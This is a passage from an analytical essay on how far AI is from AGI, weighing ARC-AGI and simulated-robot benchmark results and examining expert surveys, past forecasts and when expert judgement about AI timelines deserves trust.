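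On ARC Prize's own list, success on one version of the test transfers poorly to the next. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. If ARC-AGI-2 had measured a general ability to cope with novelty, the model should have made some headway with the games in ARC-AGI-3. Part of the gap may come from the harness, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the squared scoring formula makes weak play look even weaker.

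A less similar task gives a harder check. In late November, the firm Artificial Analysis released a test in which language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). Each model got five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself. Five of the models also have scores on ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Simulated robot (out of 100) |
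|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 57.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | 46.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.4% | 33.1 |

The models score almost the same on the ARC-AGI-3 games but very differently with the robot, so ARC-AGI-3 can no longer show which of them copes better with something new. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models in the test could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse, but none of them got any laundry into a washing machine. The main difficulty was grasping, which is not intellectual work, so this failure is stronger evidence against a capable household robot than against AGI. Results also depend on the control software. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, new control software raised the success rate at standing bottles upright from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10 with the same model.

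Performance in paid work would be the most direct evidence, at least for economic definitions of AGI, but there is still little of it. OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), but it reported gains for GPT-6.2 on an internal successor to that test. It also reported that GPT-6.2 answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy on each attempt, which would be good for a first draft but poor for accounts that nobody checks.

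Work can also pass an automatic check and still be far from finished. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use, mostly because of missing documentation, weak tests or poor quality. That model is now far out of date. Repeating the comparison with current models would show whether the share of usable code has risen along with the pass rate.

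The evidence so far is mixed. Models have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules, since nobody gave Astra the rules of the games that ARC Prize held back. But this improvement is largest in small environments that developers can imitate and score, and it carries over unevenly to other work. Chollet's 2024 criterion can test this further. If ARC Prize can again build tasks that ordinary people find easy and the best models fail, the latest scores will have overstated how general the models are. If several groups try to build such tasks and all fail, the sceptical reading will be much harder to defend.

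## How much can expert opinion tell us about the distance left?

Tests don't settle how far away AGI is, so people often turn to the opinions of AI researchers. They most often quote the finding that 76% of respondents to a survey published in March 2025 doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

### What the 76% doubted

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran the survey for a study that lasted from summer 2024 to spring 2025. It received 475 responses. About 20% of the respondents were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025).

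The 76% may represent fewer people than it seems to. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. If half of all respondents answered the AGI questions, the 76% would represent about 180 people, not 361.

Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's view that scaling up LLMs won't be enough. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* went further, since a dead end would add little to whatever approach succeeds. The 76% had only doubted that scaling up would be enough. A researcher could have answered "very unlikely" because she thought AGI needed a single new idea on top of LLMs, or because she thought LLMs were useless for reaching it. Even Hassabis, who calls LLMs a key component of AGI, could have given the same answer.

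*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) groups together two questions that people often treat separately: whether scaling will keep adding abilities, and whether those abilities will be enough for general intelligence. A no to either is reason to doubt that scaling will produce AGI, so we can't tell from the 76% which of the two worried people more. "Current approaches" was also ambiguous by then, because respondents could have counted reasoning models as more scaling or as something new.

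The respondents also had more faith in symbolic AI than the leading companies do. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning needs. It isn't clear how to measure that share. In the Riemann proof, for example, a language model supplied key steps and a symbolic program checked them, so supporters of either approach could cite it as evidence.

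The news site Cybernews ran the closest later survey between 1 and 9 October 2026, questioning 103 AI paper authors, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods are enough, and 26.2% that they might be. The fall from 76% to 52.4% doesn't show that researchers changed their minds, because the two surveys asked different people different questions, and the second sample was small.

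The Cybernews answers do show that people can doubt current methods without thinking AGI is far off. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. Of the 103 respondents, 68 said AGI already existed (23) or expected it within two years (25) or in three to five years (20). Since 54 respondents said AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 68 + 54 − 103 = 19 people must be in both groups.

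*Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) says that a November 2026 report from AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, also said scaling was hitting limits. This is further evidence that some researchers doubt scaling, but it doesn't show how many.

### The record of past forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates followed much the same pattern as non-experts', and the forecasts that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

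This is a good reason to distrust a forecast of "about twenty years" that comes without an argument. But the similarity between failed forecasts and those still open doesn't show that the open ones will fail too. Suppose that in 1980 one person predicted human-level AI in 20 years and another in 60. By 2012 only the first forecast could have failed, so any collection of failed forecasts will contain mostly short ones. The similarity shows only that people in 2012 were choosing time spans their predecessors had also chosen.

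In 2014 Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published a closer study of five well-known predictions, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, and Dreyfus's criticism of AI. They again judged experts' dates unreliable, but thought people could still learn from the reasoning behind a prediction. Dreyfus was wrong about chess, for example, but others could check his account of why hand-written rules would fail.

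Forecasts of AGI's arrival also make optimists look worse than pessimists. Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts visibly failed in 1967. A forecast made that year that human-level AI would take 200 years may be just as wrong, but nobody can show it until AGI arrives.

Forecasts about particular milestones don't have this problem, and recent ones from broad groups of experts have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. An AI did so in July 2025. Other forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred.

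### Asking how far a field has come

From about 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. The question didn't require them to predict a date, and people may know their own subfield's past much better than the future of AI as a whole. The researchers typically answered 5% to 10%, and most had noticed no acceleration.

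If a subfield covers a share *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20 / *f* years:

20 / 0.10 = 200 years, and 20 / 0.05 = 400 years

These totals include the 20 years already gone, so 180 to 380 years would remain.

The result depends heavily on the steady pace. If the pace doubles every *d* years, the distance covered after *t* years is proportional to 2^(*t*/*d*) − 1. The total time *T* then satisfies

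*f* = (2^(20/*d*) − 1) / (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1)

If *f* is 5% and the pace doubles every 10 years, then 2^(*T*/10) = 61, so *T* is about 59 years, of which 39 remain.

| Pace of progress | Years left if the last 20 covered 5% | If they covered 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 | 180 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 | 49 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 39 | 30 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 21 | 16 |

Hanson had some reason to choose the top row, because the researchers he asked reported no acceleration. But he began asking just as deep learning was taking off, and the previous 20 years were a poor guide to what came next.

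An estimate of the share of the distance covered is also meaningful only if people know the route. A translation researcher in 2010 could say how far the methods of the time had come, but she couldn't have measured progress along a route through next-word prediction, which hardly anyone in her subfield was following. Even on a known route, the choice of units can mislead, as with the rocket that had half the speed it needed but was much less than halfway to orbit.

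Greg Brockman used the same kind of measure months before he said that OpenAI had reached AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. If the figure is 75% and the work began when OpenAI was founded in December 2015, the first three-quarters took about ten years, and the rest would take a little over three at the same pace. If the work began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, the first three-quarters took 70 years, and the rest would take about 23. Gary Marcus objects that nobody can count on the pace either, since scaling laws are observed trends, not laws of nature.

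### Current forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, has four times asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. It defines this as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest round, published in September 2026, the answer was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

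| Answers collected | Every task | Years away | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The last column gives the date by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance that machines could fully take over every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the two dates in the latest survey are 56 years apart, about three times as far as the date for tasks moved in eight years. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the group asks different people each question, so no individual has to notice the conflict. Portfolio reports that the researchers aren't sure why the gap is so large.

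The forecast dates have moved earlier with each survey. The biggest change came after AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which closed on 3 August, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers, who gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

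If forecasts fully reflected the available evidence, nobody could predict which way they would move next. These forecasts moved in the same direction three times, which suggests that respondents were reacting slowly and that 2042 is perhaps somewhat late. But this is weak evidence, because there were only three moves and different people answered each time. The latest answers were almost two years old when they were published, so they predate most ARC-AGI-2 results and all ARC-AGI-3 results.

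The dates haven't moved earlier on every measure. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2040 to 2050 machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The latest AI Impacts survey's date of 2042 is still more optimistic, because it is for doing every task, which is a harder standard. When the earlier respondents were asked which kinds of research would contribute most, cognitive science came first, ahead of neural networks, faster computers and large datasets, which together produced LLMs.

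The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of such agreement by 2050.

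Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, give much earlier dates. In July 2026 they expected the first general AI system in October 2032. To qualify, one system must pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car. They expected a "weakly general" system in August 2028. That standard doesn't require a robot, but it includes a particular kind of conversation test and an old video game. Both dates partly reflect when forecasters expect somebody to build the right robot or choose to run the test. Between 2020 and 2023 the forecast for the first general system moved from around mid-century to the early 2030s, and it has changed little since, despite the progress of 2026.

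### When expert judgement is reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, but in a 2009 paper they agreed that experts' judgement deserves trust when their field is regular enough to learn from and they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They find out the next day whether it rained, and they can check whether it rained on about 70 of every 100 days for which they gave a 70% chance.

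AI researchers get that kind of feedback when they predict the next model's test scores, but not when they predict AGI, because it hasn't arrived and its first arrival can't be repeated. The field isn't very regular either, since the main way of improving models changed in 2024. People also disagree about what would count as AGI, as the argument over GPT-6 Astra showed, so even its arrival might not provide clear feedback.

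Surveying more experts helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. The latest AI Impacts survey had 1,580 respondents. If their errors were independent, averaging their answers would make the typical error about 40 times smaller (roughly the square root of 1,580). But researchers read the same papers and watch the same demonstrations. If they all overestimate how hard continual learning is, averaging won't reduce that shared error. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for any difference between those who replied and those who didn't.

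Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in these surveys, because their employers now publish less. They may know the most, as the Wright brothers did in late 1902, because they can test unreleased models. But they also stand to gain the most from predicting that AGI is near. Fortune notes that forecasts such as Amodei's, that AGI "could come as early as 2026", help to justify enormous spending on computers. Academics whose approaches have lost funding to LLMs may be tempted to overestimate how far away AGI is.

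Experts' lists of what AI still lacks are easier to check than their predicted dates for AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the AAAI study listed weaknesses including long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past events and causal reasoning. If models keep failing where the researchers expected, their opinion on whether the current approach can lead to AGI deserves more weight, even if nobody should rely on their dates.

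The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to supply some of the missing feedback. Its panel makes measurable predictions that the institute later scores, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* describes. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Portfolio adds that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. As more predictions come due, the scores could show whether the panel members who were most accurate about the near future also expect AGI sooner than the rest.
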